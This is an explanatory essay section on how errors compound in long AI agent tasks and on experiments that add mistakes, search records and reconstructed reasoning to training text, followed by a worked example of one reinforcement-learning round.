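On a longer task, a model has more chances to make a mistake, and its mistakes have more time to do damage. A model trained mostly on finished products may have learned little about how to continue after a mistake. Robotics researchers found the same problem in machines that learn by copying experts, and worked out how fast the damage can grow.

### Learning only from experts

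In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying recorded examples of an expert's behavior. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a car in a racing video game by copying a human player. A good driver seldom gets near the edge of the track, so the recordings contain few examples of getting back to the middle. If the program makes a small steering error and drifts outward, it receives images unlike those it learned from, so it steers worse and drifts further.

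Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, had already worked out a limit on the cost. Let $T$ be the number of steps, and let every step cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is off the track. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average chance that the program picks a different action from the expert's, in the situations that the expert gets into. Then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + \varepsilon T^2,$$

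where $J$ is the expected total cost. The square appears because a longer run increases both the chance of a slip and the time left to pay for it. The chance of slipping at some point is at most $\varepsilon T$, and from then on the program may pay the full cost at every step, of which there are at most $T$.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Over 10 steps, the extra cost is at most 1, out of a possible 10. Over 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is already the maximum possible cost, so the bound is uninformative. The same is true whenever $T$ is at least $1/\varepsilon$.

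An upper bound doesn't show that mistakes grow this fast, but in some problems they do. Ross and colleagues cite a case in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees only its own output. Their formula fits a learner that should write a row of zeros by copying the last digit, but accidentally flips the digit once in a hundred steps. After a flip it copies ones until another accident flips the digit back. On average it gets about half a digit wrong in a row of 10, and about 29 digits wrong in a row of 100.

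Pretraining has the same arrangement, since the model trains on real text and later has to continue from text it wrote itself.

The outlook is better if the learner also trains on situations that it reaches by its own actions. If $\varepsilon$ is its error rate in those situations, the bound becomes

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + u\,\varepsilon T.$$

Here $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $u = 1$, the extra cost is at most 0.1 over 10 steps and 1 over 100. With $u = 5$, these limits become 0.5 and 5. But if a wrong action can ruin the rest of the run even after the expert takes over, $u$ grows with $T$ and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. An expert can steer a car back onto the track in seconds, but can do little after a program deletes the only copy of a database.

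In Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, the program drives and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation the program gets into. The program then retrains on all the examples so far, and the cycle repeats. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) got little benefit from training models to correct artificial mistakes, so the mistakes probably do have to be the learner's own.

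Web text is only partly comparable to expert driving, because it contains plenty of bad homework and wrong answers. A language model's training data therefore includes mistakes, but seldom their correction. After making a mistake, a model may be continuing text that resembles its training data and still go wrong, because text with mistakes usually continues with more mistakes.

### A constant chance of error

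A simpler model of long tasks leaves unfamiliar situations out altogether. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assume that an AI gets each step right with the same probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that it never repairs an error. Its chance of getting through $t$ steps is then $p^t$. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ gives the number of steps it can complete at that rate:

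$$H = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes the 50% length (the task length at which a model succeeds half the time) ten times longer. Halving the error rate per step is enough to double that length. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore suggest progress is slowing while the length of tasks AI can finish is growing quickly, which is the "illusion" in their paper's title.

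Others have drawn the opposite lesson from similar assumptions, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (an autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it). The arithmetic is correct in both readings. Any fixed error rate will ruin a long enough task, but the formula allows the rate to fall.

The constant-error curve fits some measurements well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared it with two other simple curves on 10,664 agent runs, and it fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff, which a constant chance of error can't produce. Strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed.

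*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) gives a recent example of how small differences add up. It divides command-line tasks into segments and measures what percentage of the runs that reach a segment get past it. The average was 88% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 74% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Over six segments, that comes to 47% of Sonnet's runs and 16% of GLM's getting past all six. These figures don't test whether the error rate is constant, because the averages come from the same runs.

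The constant-error model predicts that AI will master short tasks before long ones whatever the training data contain. The fact that AI mastered short tasks first is therefore weak evidence for the argument about published text. Better evidence would be that errors make further errors more likely, or that models are bad at repairing them, because one would expect these problems in models trained on text that leaves corrections out.

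### The half-life of an agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked for signs of poor repair in METR's results. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, replaced the number of steps with the time a person would need for the task. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every such minute, its success rate halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance:

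$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

The half-life $T_{50}$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Greater reliability requires much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole, and that agents did not recover very well from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above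 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting themselves, though he noted that a mixture of stronger and weaker people would produce the same pattern.

If success fell with task length at a single half-life, an AI model's 80% horizon would be a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues put it at between a quarter and a sixth, which means success falls more gradually than a single half-life would predict. In February 2026, after Fergus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, Ord withdrew the half-life hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord's new interpretation was that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

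That reading has a problem too, which Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of the tasks in a test and fifteen minutes on the other half. It will finish 45% of the one-hour tasks and 36% of the two-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate that fit the one-hour result would give only 20% at two hours, so the agent seems to become less likely to fail as it works, even though its failure rate never changes within any task. This happens because the agent fails early on the harder tasks, and nearly all of its successes come from the easier ones.

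Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task, however precise the data. Repeated runs can help. If the failure rate is constant within each task, an agent should be as likely to finish a one-hour task twice as to finish a two-hour task once. If the rate falls as the work goes on, the agent should be more likely to finish the two-hour task, because it is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first. The comparison assumes that two-hour tasks are no harder per minute than one-hour tasks.

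Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model in METR's data. In the older of two data releases, the five strongest models all showed signs of a rising rate. In the newer release, nine of the ten strongest did in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed. A rising rate could mean that errors lead to more errors, or that the time people take understates how hard the long tasks are for AI. Zhao concludes that the same task needs to be tested at several lengths.

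### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues used a task simple enough to extend to any length. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Because the model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the list), it only had to carry out the instructions. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

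All but the two smallest of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of mistakes. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for the share to fall below half. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting an answer as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This score also fell, so the models were making new errors more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

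Accuracy may fall over many steps because the conversation gets longer, and limited memory is a rival explanation for many failures on long tasks. It may also fall because of self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to control what share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were right, which must be an effect of length. It fell further when more of them were wrong.

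Making the model bigger fixed only the first problem. With a correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were almost perfect at turn 100, but they still got worse as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of models' tendency to produce a likely continuation of the text in front of them. That tendency lets models pick up a new task from a few examples, but when the examples are wrong answers, a likely continuation is another wrong answer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied the history, not the training text, so it doesn't show that more process records would have prevented the effect.

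Thinking did prevent it. Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for success at the task instead of a likely continuation. That would fit the weak version of the argument about published text, since reinforcement learning would have corrected a habit learned from that text. Or the models may have ignored their earlier answers, which did not appear in their written reasoning. Models without thinking also improved when they could see only the most recent turns, which supports the second explanation. Ignoring earlier work is harder in a real project, where the next step has to build on it.

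Telling the Gemma3 models to check their previous total before each turn helped at first, but the checking filled their context windows and their accuracy then collapsed. The same instruction hardly improved the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Sinha and colleagues also gave models all the words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. In these 2025 tests, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 couldn't manage more than six words without written reasoning. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. GPT-5's list was about five times as long as Claude-4 Sonnet's, but by the constant-error formula their accuracy per word differed by only about 0.04 percentage points, at about 99.99% and 99.95%.

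Adding up numbers is far from real work, so Sinha and colleagues also read through failed runs from three tests of agents. They judged that something like self-conditioning was behind about 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online store) and 48% in ALFWorld (household chores described in text). One WebShop agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These judgments are subjective, and an agent may also repeat itself because it can't find a better approach, not because of its earlier mistakes.

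Later work found the same problem in tasks other than running totals. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed failed attempts at a problem to 11 models and found that performance fell by 10–20% across eight reasoning tasks. The new attempts tended to contain errors structured like the old ones. The effect persisted even when models received outside feedback or successfully checked the earlier attempt, so knowing that an attempt is wrong isn't enough to escape its influence. This makes it doubtful that thinking is a general cure, since a model revising its own failed proof can't ignore that proof as easily as it can ignore an old subtotal.

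Models also differ in how easily earlier errors mislead them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured models' accuracy on spatial reasoning problems with and without wrong answers in earlier turns. Across problems, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1's initial accuracy on a problem was a poor guide to its accuracy after wrong answers.

Models that think at length can also fail within a single long answer. *LongCoT*, a benchmark from 2026, contains 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each has a short question and a checkable answer, but solving it takes many steps that depend on one another and tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The strongest models could handle each step separately, but when the benchmark was released, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro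 solved 6.1%. Their successors may do much better.

A model can score that low even if it reasons well at each step. A model that gets each step right 97.7% of the time would solve about 10% of 100-step problems. But unlike the models in the running-total experiment, these had to work out which steps to take and in what order, so some of the failures may have come from poor planning rather than mistakes in carrying out the steps.

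### When agents repair their errors

Agents can often recover from mistakes, but in the constant-error model any mistake makes the whole task fail. A coding agent that misspells a name, for example, gets an error message, corrects the spelling and continues.

Repair is easy to add to the formula. Let $e$ be the chance of a mistake at each step, and $r$ the share of mistakes that the agent finds and fixes before they do any harm. The chance that a step ruins the task is then $e(1-r)$, and the 50% length is approximately

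$$H_{50} \approx \frac{0.693}{e(1-r)}.$$

An agent that makes a mistake at one step in a hundred and never fixes any has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an unfixed mistake. If it fixes half its mistakes, it has the same chance of completing about 139 steps, and if it fixes nine out of ten, about 693. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and fixes none would also reach about 693.

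Training on published text, which contains few corrections, should lower $e$ much more than it raises $r$. A measured time horizon can't show which of the two has improved, so researchers have to read the agents' trajectories. Kwa and colleagues did this for 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and 32 runs by a newer model. The newer model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed. The sample is small, but it suggests that part of the early growth in task length came from better repair.

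Neither $e$ nor $r$ is a fixed property of a model. An agent has to notice a mistake before it can fix it, and Kwa and colleagues found that agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out important information. Delay also makes mistakes harder to repair. An agent can change a badly chosen file format in a minute on the first day, but a month later it may have to rewrite every program that reads those files.

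## Experiments that put mistakes and reasoning back into training text

If published text teaches a model to make fewer mistakes but not how to repair them, adding records of the working process to the training text should help. Nobody can test this on the web as a whole, because most of those records don't exist. Some researchers have tested it on puzzles, where a program can write out every wrong step. Others have had a language model write the reasoning that might lie behind ordinary web pages.

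### Search records in a number game

In Countdown, a game from television, the player combines a few numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. One example from Gandhi and colleagues asks for 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A finished solution takes three lines:

- 74 + 24 = 98
- 36 + 44 = 80
- 98 − 80 = 18

A program that has to search for the answer writes much more. Its record of the same game goes like this:

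1. It tries five calculations on the starting numbers. The first is 74 − 44 = 30, which leaves 24, 36 and 30.
2. It tries five calculations on those three numbers. The first is 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12.
3. It drops that line for the moment, returns to the other four results from step 1, and tries five calculations on each.
4. It goes back to 30 and 12 and finds that 30 − 12 = 18.

That is 31 calculations instead of three. The program's search is also inefficient. It had 30 and 12 after its sixth calculation but did another 24 before subtracting one from the other to get 18. Along the way it also reached 38 and 20, which would have given the same answer.

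Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 games and trained two models from scratch, each with 250 million parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in the network). They trained one model on only the shortest solutions and the other on search records produced by 12 different strategies. Only 57% of the records reached the target, so the second model's training data contained about 285,000 solved games, compared with 500,000 for the first. Both models trained for the same number of steps. On new games, the model trained on searches solved 51% and the model trained on solutions solved 26%.

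The search model then improved by learning from its own searches. In one version, the researchers collected 100,000 of its successful searches, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle three times, which added about 5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches added about 6. The improved models also solved about 4% of 10,000 games that none of the 12 original strategies had solved, whereas a model that only copied its training records should have solved almost none.

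The main comparison is uneven, though, because the model trained on solutions wrote three calculations and stopped, while the other could try dozens of combinations before its 4,096-token window filled up. The extra attempts alone would give it an advantage. The result shows that a model can learn to search from written records of searching, but not that the records were the best use of the extra computing at test time.

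### The same game with equal computing

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* removes that advantage. Its researchers trained 17-million-parameter models on Countdown and 38-million-parameter models on Sudoku. For each game, one model learned from records of depth-first search, which follows one series of choices until it fails and then returns to the last choice. The other learned only from the correct solutions in those records. At test time, the first model wrote one long search. The second made many short, independent attempts, and the researchers counted a game as solved if any attempt was right. They compared the two at equal amounts of computation.

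The model whose training data contained no mistakes did better on Countdown, but the backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku boards, where only about 20 of the 81 cells were filled in.

The quality of the records explains part of the difference. The search program solved only 57% of the Countdown games, and the model trained on its records tended to fail on the same games. The model trained on solutions could develop its own strategy, and it solved most of its games within ten attempts. Increasing model size, up to 144 million parameters, improved Countdown results for models trained on solutions but not for those trained on search records. In Sudoku, the search program solved about 98% of the boards, so its records were much better examples. Sudoku also needs a longer chain of choices that depend on one another, and the researchers found that this favors backtracking.

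The records were also too detailed. When the researchers left out one intermediate step, so that the model had to plan one move ahead without writing it down, the Countdown model did about as well as the one trained on solutions. Mixing 32 search strategies in the training data also helped, but not enough to beat the model trained on solutions. A complete process record can be worse training text than an edited one, which complicates the idea that models simply need more of what people leave out.

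This is weaker evidence against process records for tasks where right answers are hard to recognize. Checking a Countdown solution takes seconds, so a model can make 64 guesses and keep the one that works. A researcher with 64 draft explanations of a strange result has no such test. Each independent attempt also starts from scratch, which repeats little work on a three-step puzzle but a great deal on a project in its third week.

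After reinforcement learning on the same Countdown games, the backtracking model's success rate rose to nearly 70% at the largest computing budget, well above the 57% of the program it had learned from, and its searches looked less like the program's. The model trained on solutions became much better at its first attempt, solving about four games in ten, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them hardly helped. With only 200 test games, differences of a few points mean little, but these are larger. They suggest that even mediocre process records can be a useful starting point for later practice, as the weak version of the argument would predict.

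### Mistakes followed at once by corrections

Countdown records consist mostly of failed attempts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) added only occasional mistakes to otherwise correct solutions, each followed immediately by its correction. They called the result "retry" data.

The problems resemble school word problems. One asks how many backpacks a high school has, which depends on how many film studios it has and how many backpacks are in each, and those numbers depend on others. A computer program generates the problems, and the numbers wrap around at 23 (so 17 + 13 = 7) to keep the arithmetic easy. Each step of the solution gives one quantity. The usual mistake is to start on a quantity before working out everything it depends on.

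The retry data contains false starts of this kind. The solution names a quantity that can't be computed yet, then gives a special marker that means "go back", then continues with a correct step. In the most extreme version, a false start had a 50% chance of appearing before each step.

The researchers trained GPT-2 small, which has a little over 100 million parameters, from scratch. They used the same number of training tokens for each version of the data, so versions with more mistakes covered fewer problems. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 23. In one test on 23-operation problems, accuracy was 78% after training on error-free solutions and about 95% after training on the version with the most mistakes.

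It is not obvious why including mistakes should help, since error-free text shows the model exactly what it should write. One possible reason is that a false start shows which steps are not yet possible, which a correct solution never shows directly.

Ye and colleagues also checked whether the model trained on error-free text could do as well with help. They built a detector that used the model's internal activity after each step to predict whether the quantity the model had just named could be computed yet. When the detector found an error, the model went back to the end of the previous sentence and tried again, up to ten times per solution. Accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. Keeping 16 or 32 candidate solutions and choosing the most probable one made no noticeable difference.

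They conclude that correcting errors is a different skill from detecting them, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The detector was right 99% of the time overall, but most of those cases were easy. When the model had made a mistake, the detector caught it only about 60% of the time. Regenerating worked much better with a perfect detector, so missed mistakes were at least partly why it didn't get past 80%.

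Training on so many mistakes rarely led the model to make more of them. When each step in the training data had a 20% chance of a false start, the model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. A correct step was still the most likely continuation at every point. At a 50% chance, the model went back two to four times per problem.

Timing mattered a great deal. The researchers took the model that had trained on error-free solutions and tried to add the skill afterwards with LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original network frozen and trains a small set of extra weights. They used the data with a 20% chance of a false start:

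| How the model got the retry data | Accuracy on the hardest problems |
|---|---|
| Never | 78% |
| Afterwards, LoRA with the fewest extra weights | 63% |
| Afterwards, best LoRA result | 79% |
| Afterwards, retraining the whole network | 88% |
| From the start | 92% |

Retraining the whole network took as many tokens as the original training. Ye and colleagues therefore advise developers to include mistakes and corrections in pretraining. If this result held for large models, it would be good evidence for something close to the strong version, because a model trained on finished products would have great difficulty learning to correct mistakes later. But OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models learned to search and correct themselves after pretraining. This may have been possible because the web text they started from contained some corrections, whereas the error-free data in this experiment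 contained none.

Real text doesn't come with mistakes of known type, so the researchers also tried fake ones. They took a step from later in a correct solution and inserted it early as a false start. This requires no understanding of the problem, but some of the "mistakes" are not mistakes, because the later step might already be possible at that point. With a 20% chance of a fake mistake at each step, accuracy on the hardest problems was 91%, almost as good as with real mistakes. With a 50% chance, the model learned to reject good steps, and accuracy fell to 61%, far below that of the model that had seen no mistakes.

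The fake mistakes worked better here than in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. They resembled the mistakes the models were already making, and they were present from the beginning of training. But every correction came within a few words of the mistake, so a model could learn this perfectly and still be unable to handle a decision that turns out badly a month later.

### Backtracking without written records

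In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) report that a model backtracked in useful ways without being taught to, which seems to point the other way.

The model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. It can repeat the middle four layers as many times as users choose before it produces the next token, whereas an ordinary language model passes each token through a fixed series of layers. This lets Huginn do more computing on a hard question without writing anything down, which is known as latent reasoning. Because Huginn trained with varying numbers of repetitions, researchers can stop it after any repetition and see which answer it would give.

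Cui and Ye did this for 30 repetitions on 260 questions with four possible answers, and shuffled the order of the answers 25 times. One question points out that starfish aren't fish and asks what they are classified as. Huginn's top answer was "fish" at first, then "echinoderm". In 32% of cases, one answer stayed on top for at least three repetitions before Huginn settled on another. The earlier answer was the one closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Huginn also took 54% more repetitions to settle when the wrong answers were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

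Huginn's accuracy was 34% higher when it switched. But only 52% of the switches ended at the right answer, so if the 34% is a relative gain, Huginn was right about 39% of the time when it didn't switch. Huginn is a weak model, and the test gave it four choices per question. The comparison doesn't show that switching caused the higher accuracy, since the questions that led to a switch may have differed from the others.

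Whether this contradicts the argument about published text depends on what Huginn had read. If it had seen only finished products, then backtracking would have appeared without any process records to learn from. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, who built Huginn, give a full list of its training data, and it is not a collection of finished prose. They trained it on 800 billion tokens and deliberately favored code and mathematical reasoning, to give reasoning the best chance of emerging. Besides books, papers and encyclopedia articles, the list includes:

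- questions and answers from Stack Exchange, and chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system
- a collection of code commits
- CLRS-Text, which writes out the steps of textbook algorithms
- several large sets of mathematics problems with worked solutions, and a set called reasoning-base-20k.

Geiping and colleagues point out that their design needs no specially written reasoning examples, and nobody showed Huginn how to revise a guess inside its layers. But its training data included a fair amount of text that shows the process of working something out. It is unclear how much of that text involved backtracking, and nobody has trained a second Huginn without such text. We therefore can't tell from this finding whether finished products alone would have been enough.

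It is also uncertain how much reasoning happens in those repeated layers. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn small sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer at once. If it worked in steps, the intermediate result, 6, should have become prominent inside the network before the answer, 7. In 67 sums Huginn got right, both became more prominent together, with the final answer usually ahead. In most of the examples, the order briefly reversed around the sixth repetition, which they couldn't explain.

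More repetitions helped little on harder problems. On GSM8K, a test of school math word problems, Huginn scored 3.1% with four repetitions and 4.9% with 32 when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, and it did no better with 256. When it could write out its reasoning, it scored 25% or 38%, depending on how strictly the answers were marked.

The two sets of results are compatible because switching between listed answers is much easier than building a solution whose steps depend on one another. Huginn's switches are also backtracking only in a loose sense, since all four answers were available to it throughout.

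### Reconstructing the thoughts behind a text

These puzzles have no equivalent in ordinary writing, because no program can generate the search behind a history book. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* proposes guessing that search. Ordinary pretraining fits a model to $p(X)$, the probability of the text alone. The paper fits one to $p(Z, X)$, the joint probability of the text and the latent thoughts behind it, so the model first produces a thought and then the text that follows from it. Since the real thoughts are gone, another model has to supply substitutes.

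The researchers cut each web page into passages of about eight sentences. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, a passage and the three before it, and prompted it to write the missing background knowledge and reasoning. For example, one page on principal component analysis, a way of simplifying data, describes shifting the data so that its average is zero as a necessary step but hardly explains why. The inserted thought adds that without this step, the variances would be skewed and the method would pick the wrong directions.

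Each thought then went before or after its passage, at random. The model learns to think and then write when the thought comes first, and to infer what a text's author might have been thinking, written $q(Z \mid X)$, when it comes after. Markers around each thought separate it from the page's text.

The test used TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that had gone through ordinary pretraining but hadn't specialized in mathematics. The researchers continued its training on 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages, with a total training budget of 8 billion tokens. They scored the results on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

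| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of new pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Pages rewritten by GPT-4o-mini with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Pages with thoughts inserted | 25.4% | 33.6% |

In the second row, inserting thoughts into a small collection improved results more than replacing it with about seventeen times as much real text. But GPT-4o-mini is far better at math than TinyLlama, so some of the gain must come from learning from a stronger model. The third row is the fairer comparison because the alternative there also has this advantage, and inserting thoughts still improved results more.

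Another control separated the thoughts from the passages they explained and mixed the two at random. The MATH score fell only to 22.4%, but the GSM8K score fell to 20.2%. Most of the benefit on MATH therefore came from having GPT-4o-mini's reasoning anywhere in the data, while the benefit on GSM8K depended heavily on placing each thought next to its own passage.

To find out whether a model could manage without a stronger teacher, the researchers had TinyLlama write its own thoughts. It began with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini for 240 million tokens of text and then went through a repeated cycle on a separate, fixed collection of 1.92 billion tokens:

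1. The current model writes four candidate thoughts for each passage.
2. Each candidate gets a weight, and a weighted random draw picks one.
3. The researchers go back to the original TinyLlama and train it on the pages with the chosen thoughts.
4. The newly trained model writes the candidates for the next round.

The weight is

$$w = \frac{p(Z, X)}{q(Z \mid X)} = \frac{p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)}{q(Z \mid X)}.$$

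The product $p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)$ is high for a thought that is plausible and makes the passage easy to predict. Dividing by $q$ to get the weight corrects for the fact that the model proposes some thoughts much more often than others. In an example with invented numbers (real ones would be far smaller), thought A has $p(Z) = 0.02$, $p(X \mid Z) = 0.01$ and $q = 0.4$, so its weight is 0.0005. Thought B has $p(Z) = 0.01$, $p(X \mid Z) = 0.06$ and $q = 0.2$, so its weight is 0.003. If these were the only two candidates, B would be drawn six times out of seven, mainly because it makes the text six times as probable.

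MATH scores rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when the researchers also trained the models briefly on sample problems. The models beat others trained on the raw pages with the same amount of computing, and writing more candidates per passage improved the results. GSM8K scores fell from round to round but stayed above those of the raw-text models. The decline disappeared after training on sample problems, so it may have happened because so much mathematical text made the models worse at understanding ordinary English.

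These rounds are the section's best evidence on the argument's second premise, that models learn only what their text shows. The model received no new human writing after the start, and no one told it which answers were right. It improved by extracting more from the same finished products. Published text apparently contains recoverable information about the reasoning behind it, and ordinary training misses much of that information, at least in a model of this size.

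However, the method can only recover reasoning that left some trace in the finished text. A good guesser could work out where the 7 in the proof about $x^2$ came from, but the printed solution to the windmill problem contains no sign that most contestants first tried the convex hull. A model can invent a false start, but it can't learn from the solution which one the contestants made.

The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini for background and step-by-step derivations but did not ask for false starts, and they describe the results as consistent and clean. The inserted thoughts are therefore closer to explanatory notes than to a record of someone working through a problem. The researchers call their method "myopic" because it works passage by passage and may miss the planning behind research papers, novels and large codebases.

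### Reasoning added after the text

*Thinking Augmented Pre-Training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method on a larger scale. A model is prompted to imitate an expert thinking hard about a document, and its output is appended to that document. The method doesn't involve cutting passages, using weights or repeating rounds.

Wang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on ordinary documents and the other on documents with thinking attached. Because the thinking took up space, the second model's training text covered only about a third as many documents. It still scored 50.1% on GSM8K against the first model's 19.2%, 21.8% on MATH against 9.1%, and 46.7% on a broad test of academic knowledge against 26.2%. Wang and colleagues estimate that adding thinking cuts the training data needed for a given level of performance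 to a third.

The gap grew after both models trained on 350,000 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On a set of 500 competition problems, the model first trained on text with added thinking scored 82.4% and the other 33.8%. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the scores were 35.2% and 1.0%. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding about timing, since the same later training helped much more when the model had trained on written reasoning from the start.

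The added text comes after the document and gives a reader's thoughts about it, rather than reconstructing how the author wrote it. Its large benefit suggests that models learn from explanation in general, whether or not it resembles the author's missing process. The result therefore supports the argument about process records less strongly than it first appears to.

The gain may have other causes. The thinking came from a model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason partly through reinforcement learning. Some of what the 8-billion-parameter model learned therefore probably came from another model's reinforcement learning. The method also shifts training towards difficult material, because documents that call for advanced reasoning received about 50% more thinking than those that call for none.

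Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained on added thinking can outperform the model that wrote it, because explaining an answer is easier than finding it. One of their 7-billion-parameter models scored 73.6% on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, while the model that wrote the thinking scored 49.9%. But their model was also trained on examples from DeepSeek-R1. A similar model that had the same training on those examples but never saw the added thinking scored 69.1%, so most of the lead came from the examples.

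All of these gains were measured on exams or short questions. Neither the study of latent thoughts nor the one by Wang and colleagues tested its models on a long project, where missing process should hurt most. Their training text couldn't have shown a long project in full, either. Wang and colleagues packed their documents into samples of 8,000 tokens, so no sample could show a decision and its consequences more than 8,000 tokens apart.

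## Training on practice and on records of real work

Reasoning added to a web page can't show how a project develops over several days. AI developers can get that information from the attempts a model makes while practicing and from records of people and agents doing real work.

### One round of practice

Suppose a program that counts the days between two dates gets leap years wrong. One round of reinforcement learning on this bug might go as follows.

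1. Software gives the model the project's files and a description of the problem, and starts eight separate attempts.
2. In each attempt, the model writes an action, such as a command to open a file, and the software carries it out and returns the result. In the third attempt, the model edits the wrong file and runs the program, which prints 59 days between January 1 and March 1, 2024, instead of 60. The model undoes its edit, finds the faulty leap-year rule and corrects it.
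3. When an attempt ends, the software runs a set of automatic tests on the code. The attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Only the third and sixth attempts score 1.
4. The training procedure compares each score with the average, 0.25. It makes what the model wrote in the two successful attempts more likely, and what it wrote in the other six less likely.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this kind of training needs no human labeling, because a program checks the results. If $y_i$ is the text the model wrote in attempt $i$, and $r_i$ is the score, a common version moves the model's connection strengths $\theta$ in the direction

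$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the $N$ attempts. The last factor is the change that would raise the probability of that text fastest. Here each success has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25.

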